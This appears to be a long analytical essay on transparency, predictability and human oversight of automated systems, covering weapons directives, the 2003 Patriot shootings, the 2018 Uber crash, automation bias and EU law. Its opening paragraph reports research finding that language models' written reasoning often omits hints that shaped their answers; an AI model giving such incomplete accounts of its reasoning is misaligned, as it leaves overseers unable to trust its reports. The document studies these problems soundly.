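Investigators need a record that the system made at the time, because an explanation produced later, whether by a person or by the system itself, can be plausible and wrong. Even the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers may omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

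A log that only the airport can read may help identify the person at fault, but the passenger can't learn from it what happened. She also has an interest in knowing beforehand that a machine will screen her luggage, so that she can object or pack differently. Respect for her seems to require at least that someone tell her what happened and consider her complaint. It need not require disclosing the scanner's code, which she probably couldn't read and which a smuggler might use to avoid detection.

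### Transparent dice and opaque classifiers

A system can be transparent without being predictable, and vice versa, although people often mention the two together, as the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies does.

Suppose the airport also searches one suitcase in twenty at random and publishes the program that picks them. For each suitcase, the program rolls an electronic twenty-sided die and diverts the suitcase if the die shows 20. Anyone can understand this program completely and still be unable to foresee which suitcases it will divert. The daily total is easier to predict. On a day with 2,000 suitcases, the program will divert 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or just under 10, so the total will be between about 80 and 120 on about 95% of such days.

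Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a neural network to separate green bottles from clear ones. The bottles all pass at the same speed under the same lamp. Nobody at the plant can say how the network turns an image into a decision, but in a trial of 20,000 bottles it put only 40 in the wrong bin. The foreman can predict with great confidence where the next bottle will go. In Holland Michel's terms, the network is technically predictable, as long as the plant doesn't start accepting brown bottles or change the lamp.

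Predictability is enough for sorting bottles, because the foreman only wants each bottle in the right bin and nobody is owed an explanation. For the random searches, the airport wants individual choices to be unpredictable, because a smuggler who could foresee them would travel on another day. But passengers have good reason to want the rule made public, since otherwise they could not tell random searches from searches of people the guards dislike. Even if the program is published, somebody also has to check that the die is fair and that the airport runs the published program.

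Weapons need a different combination. If a weapon rolled a die to choose between a barracks and the school next to it, publishing the program would show its user why she shouldn't launch it, but wouldn't help her use it safely. She needs to be able to predict that it will not attack the school. An opaque tank detector might let her prevent harm in an empty desert if engineers have tested it thoroughly there. If she takes it somewhere less familiar, she can predict less, so she needs more information while it operates and more time to act on that information.

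Records are necessary no matter how predictable a system is. The tank detector may have behaved exactly as its makers expected and still have killed a farmer because someone set the required confidence too low. Without a record of the setting, an investigator could not tell this mistake from a fault in the weapon.

### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and usually called Directive 3000.09, turns some of these needs into design requirements. Its general rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about the use of force. The directive also sets three requirements for the interface between person and weapon, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets.

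| The interface must | On an anti-missile gun, for example | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Be readily understandable to trained operators | The panel makes clear that the crew choose the mode and the gun chooses when to fire | Whether operators must understand why the gun picks a target |
| Provide transparent feedback on system status | A display shows whether the gun is on automatic and whether its radar works | When the feedback must arrive, and whether "status" includes what the gun will do next |
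| Provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions | One switch takes the gun off automatic | How quickly deactivation must take effect |

The timing of feedback matters most for a weapon that is out of contact. Wood quotes these three requirements when he explains what control requires beyond a person's presence, but the weapons he defends can satisfy them only until launch. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within a time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or obtain more input from the operator, and a weapon that is out of contact can only end the attack.

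The directive also covers people other than operators. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that depends on how bad an unintended attack could be. "Explainable by" requires that staff be able to explain the technology themselves, so it is not enough for the weapon to display an explanation. Another provision calls for auditable documentation and design procedures, which should help investigators.

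The directive does much less for people outside the department. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior-level review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons. Congress has since required the department to report to the congressional defence committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore ask questions on the public's behalf, but a family whose house was destroyed by one of these weapons may never learn whether anyone had reviewed the weapon. Keeping a sensor's weaknesses secret protects soldiers, but it is harder to justify concealing whether a weapon already in use has passed a review.

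Some systems are exempt from part or all of the directive. An anti-missile gun that defends a crewed ship under an operator's supervision does not need the senior review, though the interface requirements still apply. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, which may exclude the software that recommends targets to an officer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. The exclusion matters because an officer who relies on recommendations needs to understand their limits at least as much as a gun's crew needs to understand the gun's.

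The directive seems not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The department seems not to have published a new version by early December, though it could have adopted one without announcing it.

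The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version might emphasise. The White House wants military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Status feedback and an off switch fit this definition well, but the definition does not mention understanding why a system acts. The memorandum also bars companies from materially modifying a system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, a kind of transparency that the interface requirements omit. A commander who relies on last month's tests would want to know about such a change.

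### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An opaque system can be made more transparent to its operator by having it explain its recommendations. If the scanner marks the part of the suitcase that looks suspicious, the guard may notice that it has mistaken a hairdryer for a gun, but the mark may also make her more inclined to believe the scanner.

Experiments have found that transparency can both help and hinder people who use a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people over several experiments to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how the model weighed each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its predictions. People who could see how the two-feature model worked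 were best at predicting its output. But when a model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, people who could see how it worked were worse at correcting the mistake than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail gave people too much information to take in.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were favourable and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as the people themselves. People did better with the system's help than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

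When explanations make a guard less likely to catch a scanner's errors, her overall accuracy can still rise. To take invented figures, suppose the scanner is right about 90 suitcases in 100, and the guard decides each time whether to follow its recommendation. Without explanations, she follows 80 of the 90 correct recommendations and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, so she makes 80 + 5 = 85 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 88 of the correct ones and 8 of the incorrect ones, so she makes 88 + 2 = 90 correct decisions. But she now catches two errors instead of five, so the airport should not count on her as a safeguard against the scanner's mistakes.

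In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people in five studies solved mazes with advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept bad advice when the maze was hard and checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference.

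This helps explain the conflicting results. A list of the weights a model gives to bathrooms and floor area does not help much in valuing an unusual flat. A mark on an X-ray image shows the guard where to look, so she can check the object herself. An explanation is therefore more useful if it points to evidence that a person can inspect independently of the system. However, these were mostly low-stakes tasks, and the participants were not trained guards or soldiers. A trained operator might do better, or might have even less time to check.

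### Can an opaque system be under control?

If explanations can mislead people about a system, one might conclude that only systems people understand should be considered. The first premise of this argument is that a person controls a system only if she can establish that it responds to the right reasons. The second is that nobody can establish this without knowing how the system reaches its decisions. Since nobody knows this about an opaque system, it would follow that no opaque system is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition seems to support the first premise, because it requires responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable.

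Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, makes a related argument in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. It argues that adequately understanding a system's effects depends on explainability and traceability as well as predictability and reliability. It adds that many of the more complex systems could not be under meaningful human control, and that simulations cannot test them reliably.

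The usual reply is that people responsibly rely on many things whose workings they cannot inspect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain. A customs officer cannot find out how her dog recognises heroin. She cannot inspect a colleague's reasoning either, and if she asks why he was suspicious of a passenger, his answer may be a guess about his own reasons. Wood likewise counts his learning thermostat as under his control, although its adjustments are not immediately transparent to him.

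The reply shows that the second premise is too strong, because we can sometimes find out what a thing responds to by testing it. But the three comparisons support different conclusions. Doctors trusted aspirin because it had worked for many patients and its composition stayed the same. The customs officer trusts the dog partly because she can open the suitcase after every alert. The colleague is less like an opaque machine than he first appears, since he shares most of her assumptions, can answer questions and can take the blame.

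### What scientists can control without understanding

Scientists also use opaque systems and have thought hard about when to believe the results. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to research. In his version, tracking requires a method to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. Tracing requires at least one scientist to be able to follow, by those same standards, how the method reached its result. On his account, scientists have more control the more fully a method meets the two conditions.

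Ratti argues against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thought machine learning might push humans away from the centre of science. Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about it that matters for knowledge. Deep neural networks are a good example because they store information in a distributed way. In an ordinary scientific model, one variable might stand for the thickness of part of the brain. In a deep network, many nodes together may represent one feature, and each node helps to represent many features, so a scientist may not be able to point to anything that stands for thickness.

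Ratti replies that opacity matters for some goals and not others, and his main example is cancer research. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to know which parts of the cell act on which others. They cannot learn this from a network with very many features, because they cannot match its components and connections to those of the cell. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's sorting with clinical and laboratory measurements that do not depend on the network. If the two agree, Ratti thinks, opacity has not impaired their control over the classification.

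He adds that people make many choices around the opaque part of a system, and can make those choices openly. One is how to weigh different errors. For the airport scanner, precision (*P*) is the share of diverted suitcases that really contain something forbidden, and recall (*R*) is the share of forbidden items that the scanner catches. A common way to combine them is

*F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

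where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one scanner has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, the first scores about 0.64 and the second about 0.82, so the manager will buy the second, and more innocent passengers will have their suitcases opened. She can make this choice, publish it and defend it without knowing anything about the network's nodes.

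This supports the comparison with drugs and dogs, but Ratti's own account of how machine learning fails limits it. Like the program that detected snow instead of wolves, a network may classify medical images as showing cancer because of non-medical information accidentally left in them. It may then agree with the laboratory on every image from one hospital and fail at the next. Agreement with an independent measurement is therefore good evidence only if the test separates the relevant features from the accidental clues that usually accompany them.

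Testers can sometimes find out what a system relies on without looking inside it. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he was reacting to small movements that people made when he reached the right number. But Pfungst had to suspect that the questioner was giving Hans cues before he could test for it. Looking inside a system is valuable partly because it can suggest what to test.

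### Where nobody can open the suitcase

A weapon that classifies vehicles is in some ways like the cancer classifier, because testers know which vehicles on a range are tanks, and inspectors may be able to identify a wreck afterwards. An opaque weapon could therefore be under adequate control against tanks in a well-tested setting, so the claim that opacity always excludes control seems wrong. Stop Killer Robots has a stronger objection to simulations, which can't reveal that a weapon relies on a clue nobody thought to simulate.

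The comparison is much weaker for a weapon that classifies people. Whether a man is a combatant depends on what he is doing and why, and there may be no laboratory measurement to check the weapon's classification against. An attack can also destroy the evidence, and the people who record the dead as combatants may be the same people who approved the weapon. When its classifications can't be checked, they have much less reason to trust the weapon than a customs officer has to trust a dog when she can search the suitcases it barks at.

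A good test record also doesn't provide a reason to someone who is owed one. If the scanner wrongly diverts a suitcase, "the machine is usually right, and we checked" is probably enough for the owner, but it is a poor answer for the family of a man whom a weapon misidentified as a soldier. The officer could explain why she launched the weapon there, but nobody could explain why it selected him. People may therefore have enough control over an opaque system to prevent harm, but not enough to justify themselves to its victims.

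Ratti also warns that tools affect their users' goals. Biologists traditionally want to explain diseases, but those who rely on opaque networks may come to favour classification because the networks do it well. Similarly, an airport could count the knives it finds and stop asking why the scanner diverts so many suitcases from one country, and an army could come to focus on counting destroyed vehicles.

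The comparison with drugs also requires that somebody keep checking the system after deployment. Regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug, because trials miss some of them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Congress's audit office surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors an opaque system in use, its operators are relying on test results that may no longer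 reflect how it behaves.

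## People who supervise a system without controlling it

When testing can't show how a system will behave in use, the usual remedy is to have a person watch it and step in if something goes wrong. But being in or on the loop does not guarantee that the person can change what happens.

### What intervention requires

Suppose a nurse supervises a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein and adjusts the dose to his breathing. If the pump starts to give too much, she needs five things to protect him.

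| Condition | What the nurse needs | How control fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to notice the fault and stop the pump | The whole overdose enters the vein in two seconds |
| Knowledge | An understanding of how the pump fails and how the patient is doing | Nobody has told her that the pump misreads patients who shiver |
| Attention | Her mind on the pump at the right moment | She is watching twenty pumps that have all worked for months |
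| Authority | Permission to overrule the pump | Only a doctor may change a dose, and he is in surgery |
| A working means of acting | A control that stops the pump | The stop button does nothing during a software update |

A nurse with full authority to stop the pump is no help to the patient if she is looking at another bed. If each condition held on 95 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all five would hold together on only about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). In practice they are not independent, because shortcomings in the others use up time. She will succeed only if

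time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act and for the action to take effect

A distracted nurse takes longer to notice a problem, a badly trained one takes longer to understand it, and one who has to telephone a doctor takes longer to decide what to do. So thirty seconds may be enough time for one supervisor to respond but not for another.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators must understand how a system selects targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them. Operators must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting it, and to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want international law to contain these conditions, and they consider control at the moment of use more important than control during design. Wood, who thinks that people can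 control a weapon through rules they set beforehand, would disagree. But Bode and Watts's evidence is a problem for anyone who relies on an operator to correct the rules' mistakes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the two shootings made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate so high that the Army's air defence commander asked for a separate assessment of human performance. That was two engagements out of eleven, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often such errors would happen in another war. But Bode and Watts report that near misses had already occurred in the 1991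 Gulf War and in training.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software compares their flight with stored profiles and shows each one as a symbol on a screen. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they might be the target. The profile covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply from the Tornado.

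The crew had the authority and the means to act, but they lacked much of the knowledge they needed to do so. The Army knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Bode and Watts, it treated this as a software problem that engineers were about to fix and did not tell the operators directly. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had also done badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that Patriot officers had spent twelve years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

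Accounts differ on how much the crew did. Bode and Watts say that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode, in which the system, once an operator has made it ready, can fire on its own unless the crew veto the shot within a few seconds. The British Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile. The difference matters less than it might seem, because either way the crew's main evidence about an aircraft was the symbol on the screen.

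The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. According to MIT Technology Review, the board also judged Patriot a "substantial success" because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. Both judgements are reasonable. A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. In 2003, however, the coalition deployed 62 batteries, faced few missiles and had many of its own aircraft in the air.

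A greater role would not have helped a crew without better information. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with these systems as an Army psychologist and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such complex automation reliably. The Army's remedy after the shootings shows how hard it is to meet one condition without losing another. Before firing, crews now had to get permission from an Air Force authority, which presumably had a wider view of the airspace. But ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that, in Hawley's view, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight".

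### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

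| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alarm |
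| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the car begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to turn the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered them.

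Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a British test that recreated the crash, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

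All this made the operator's attention essential, but Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone and spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. When Vasquez looked up, she had one second left. Unlike the Patriot crew, she had the knowledge she needed to intervene and, until she looked away, enough time to do so.

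The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

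### Why people stop checking

Both cases involved people who relied too much on a machine, but in different ways. The Patriot crew accepted the system's output, which is automation bias in the usual sense. Vasquez had stopped monitoring the car, which researchers usually call automation complacency. She had no false report to accept, since the car issued no report until it was too late. Bias and complacency tend to occur together, and some writers, including Bode and Watts, use the terms interchangeably.

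A complacent supervisor, however, may need an alarm or a second person in the car, while a biased one, who may be offloading her decision in Wood's sense, needs evidence that does not come from the machine.

The problem gets worse as machines become more reliable, because people are worse at detecting a system's failures when they are rare, according to research cited by the NTSB. If a pump makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 doses, a nurse who checks every dose will make 9,999 checks that change nothing for each one that catches an error. She may reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere, but if she stops checking, she will miss the dangerous dose. A machine that fails rarely enough for people to stop watching it may still fail too often to be left unsupervised.

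Supervisors need to know when a machine is likely to be wrong. Telling them to distrust it, or giving them a general warning about automation bias, does not provide that knowledge, and distrust can itself lead to mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Bode and Watts describe this as a case of too little trust, because the ship's instruments showed the aircraft's movements correctly and the crew disregarded them.

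### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, investigators can easily find the person who was supposed to intervene. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how that person often takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

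One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators did make mistakes, but the panel's design made those mistakes likely, so "operator error" is a poor description of what went wrong.

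Bode and Watts describe a more recent case, although they do not use Elish's term for it. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The operator's superiors had warned him that cruise missiles were on the way. He had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach his superiors for authorisation. Iranian officials blamed human error. Someone may have made a mistake, but this explanation leaves out who had put an operator with so little information and time in a position to make it.

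Vasquez is a harder case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her seat to respond instantly. It would clearly be unreasonable if she had been watching the road and the car had given her 0.2 seconds' warning of something she could not see, but she could have seen Herzberg and chose to watch a video instead.

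Vasquez had a real opportunity to prevent the death, so she was not merely a crumple zone. Elish's idea still explains part of the outcome, because the people who removed the second operator and left the videos unwatched could also have prevented the death, and no court convicted them. A company that depends on an employee's constant attention, knowing that people are bad at sustaining it, is at fault for doing so, and the employee's own fault does not reduce the company's.

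### Measuring control in partly automated cars

Millions of drivers must supervise cars that steer and brake themselves, which puts them in something like Vasquez's position. In two studies, researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to measure whether such drivers have meaningful human control, or at least feel that they do.

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", within about twenty words of terms such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged from each passage how the driver had felt about the car's behaviour and whether the car had tracked her reasons, meaning that it had done what she expected.

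In all 37 passages in which drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. Feeling safe was a less reliable sign of tracking, since 13 of the 54 passages in which drivers felt safe also described a failure to track. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could step in. One kept a foot near the pedal in case the car braked suddenly. Others felt safe because they had deferred to the car, including one who did not see why it had changed lanes but had come to assume that it was right. A questionnaire about feeling safe would not distinguish the first driver, who has kept control, from the second, who may be losing it.

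The counts are of passages, not people, and come from volunteers keen enough to test unfinished software. The evidence of both tracking and feeling came from drivers' own descriptions, so a driver who felt frightened may have been more likely to describe the car as having done the wrong thing.

The second study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, avoids this last problem by recording what drivers do. Twenty-four people, all students or researchers at the university or their contacts, sat in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They overtook slower traffic on a country road at a fixed speed of 50 km/h. In each of the eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had done nothing.

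The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation. In shared control, both applied force to the wheel together. In traded control, the automation gave way completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and took over again after she had relaxed for more than a second. Drivers reacted sooner to the failures under shared control and stayed further from a collision. This supports keeping the supervisor physically involved, so that she is already taking part when something goes wrong.

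After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers confirmed only one of the fifteen links they had predicted between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. The car had no understanding of any driver, since it followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

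Drivers who reacted more slowly also felt more in control, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction from the prediction. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like controlling the car. They call their results preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated drive, about once every two minutes. The study can therefore show how alert people intervene, but not whether they would still be alert after a year of uneventful commuting.

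### Laws that rely on a human supervisor

European law relies on human supervisors in two main ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

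The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. If a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the organisation can say that the decision was not solely automated. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for her chances of repaying. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a human at the end of the process therefore does not remove the protection if that person nearly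 always follows the machine.

The ruling's test is how people use a score rather than whether a person is present, which is an improvement. But it doesn't specify how strong the reliance must be. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores. If it refuses 70, the conclusion is less clear, because a careful loan officer might refuse the same number by agreeing with a score that is usually right.

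Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

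These provisions deal well with knowledge, authority and the means of acting, but they deal much less with time and attention. No clause limits how many decisions one person may oversee in an hour or sets a minimum share of errors that she must catch, and a person who is aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot crew.

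The requirements also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

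### Does requiring oversight make flawed systems respectable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies assign them. The policies also let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it might otherwise have hesitated to use, on the ground that a human will catch the errors. When the human misses them, the agency and the seller can blame her.

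Uber's programme fits this description rather well, although Uber is a company, not a government. Its engineers knew the car was unfinished, and the presence of an operator made it seem acceptable to test the car on public roads. If Uber had assumed operators would often look away, it would have had a strong reason to keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from badly run oversight. Organisations can train supervisors on the machine's actual failures, limit their workload, and check that they are paying attention. Uber did much of this after the crash. It put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem.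 But Uber also reactivated Volvo's braking system and gradually stopped holding back its own. Those two changes may have helped more, because they made a moment's inattention less dangerous.

Organisations can also test supervisors, as some airports do. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real suitcases and records whether the guard notices them. If she finds 150 of 200, the airport can estimate that she catches about 75 per cent of such items, give or take 6 points. The test also makes her more attentive, because she now sees a weapon several times a day instead of once in a career. A bank could similarly mix deliberately wrong credit scores into a loan officer's work, correcting them before anyone lost a loan, and a company could use the same method to test staff who approve requests from software agents.

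Such tests include only errors that people have thought of, so a guard who finds every fake pistol may still miss an unfamiliar weapon. A Patriot crew would have to be tested in a simulator, where they would expect something to happen. But even an imperfect test would show whether a supervisor catches most errors or hardly any, and current law seldom requires organisations to find this out.

Green could accept most of this reply, because he does not want to remove humans from decisions. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight will work, and submit both to public review before it starts using one. The remaining disagreement is about what to assume without evidence. The AI Act is based largely on the assumption that a well-placed, well-trained person can oversee a system, while Green assumes that she can't until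 somebody shows otherwise.

His assumption seems safer where errors are serious and hard to reverse, because otherwise the people the system harms are the ones who discover that the oversight did not work. It need not rule out every system whose supervisors do badly in tests. If a supervisor catches one error in five in testing, an agency could still use the system provided its errors would be tolerable with nobody watching, but it could not honestly cite her as the reason the system is safe. Whether her interventions make the results better or worse overall is a separate question.

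## What control costs in speed and accuracy

A supervisor who catches some of a system's errors may still make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. Other kinds of control also have drawbacks, since approval takes time, a model that people can understand may be less accurate, and a system with narrow limits can't adapt. Better design removes some of these conflicts, but not all.

### When overrides add errors

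Even a careful supervisor can add errors. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A supervisor who reviews them all corrects 15 of the errors but wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 right decisions, so the number of errors rises to 50 − 15 + 38 = 73.

She wrongly overrides only 4 per cent of the right decisions, but there are nineteen right decisions for every wrong one, so even this low rate adds many errors. To break even, she could wrongly override only 15 of the 950 right decisions, or about 1.6 per cent.

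Some errors are worse than others, though. Suppose the system sets drug doses in a hospital. The 15 errors she corrects would have been overdoses, while her 38 wrong overrides only delay a dose that was fine. If each corrected error is five times as harmful as each new one, she prevents 75 units of harm and causes 38, so she is worth having. More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects, and *h* the harm of a corrected error relative to a new one. She reduces total harm only if her rate of wrong overrides is below

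*hce* / (1 − *e*)

This threshold falls as the system improves. If the system made 5 errors in 1,000 decisions and she still corrected 30 per cent of them, her overrides would prevent more errors than they caused only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 660 of its right decisions. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful.

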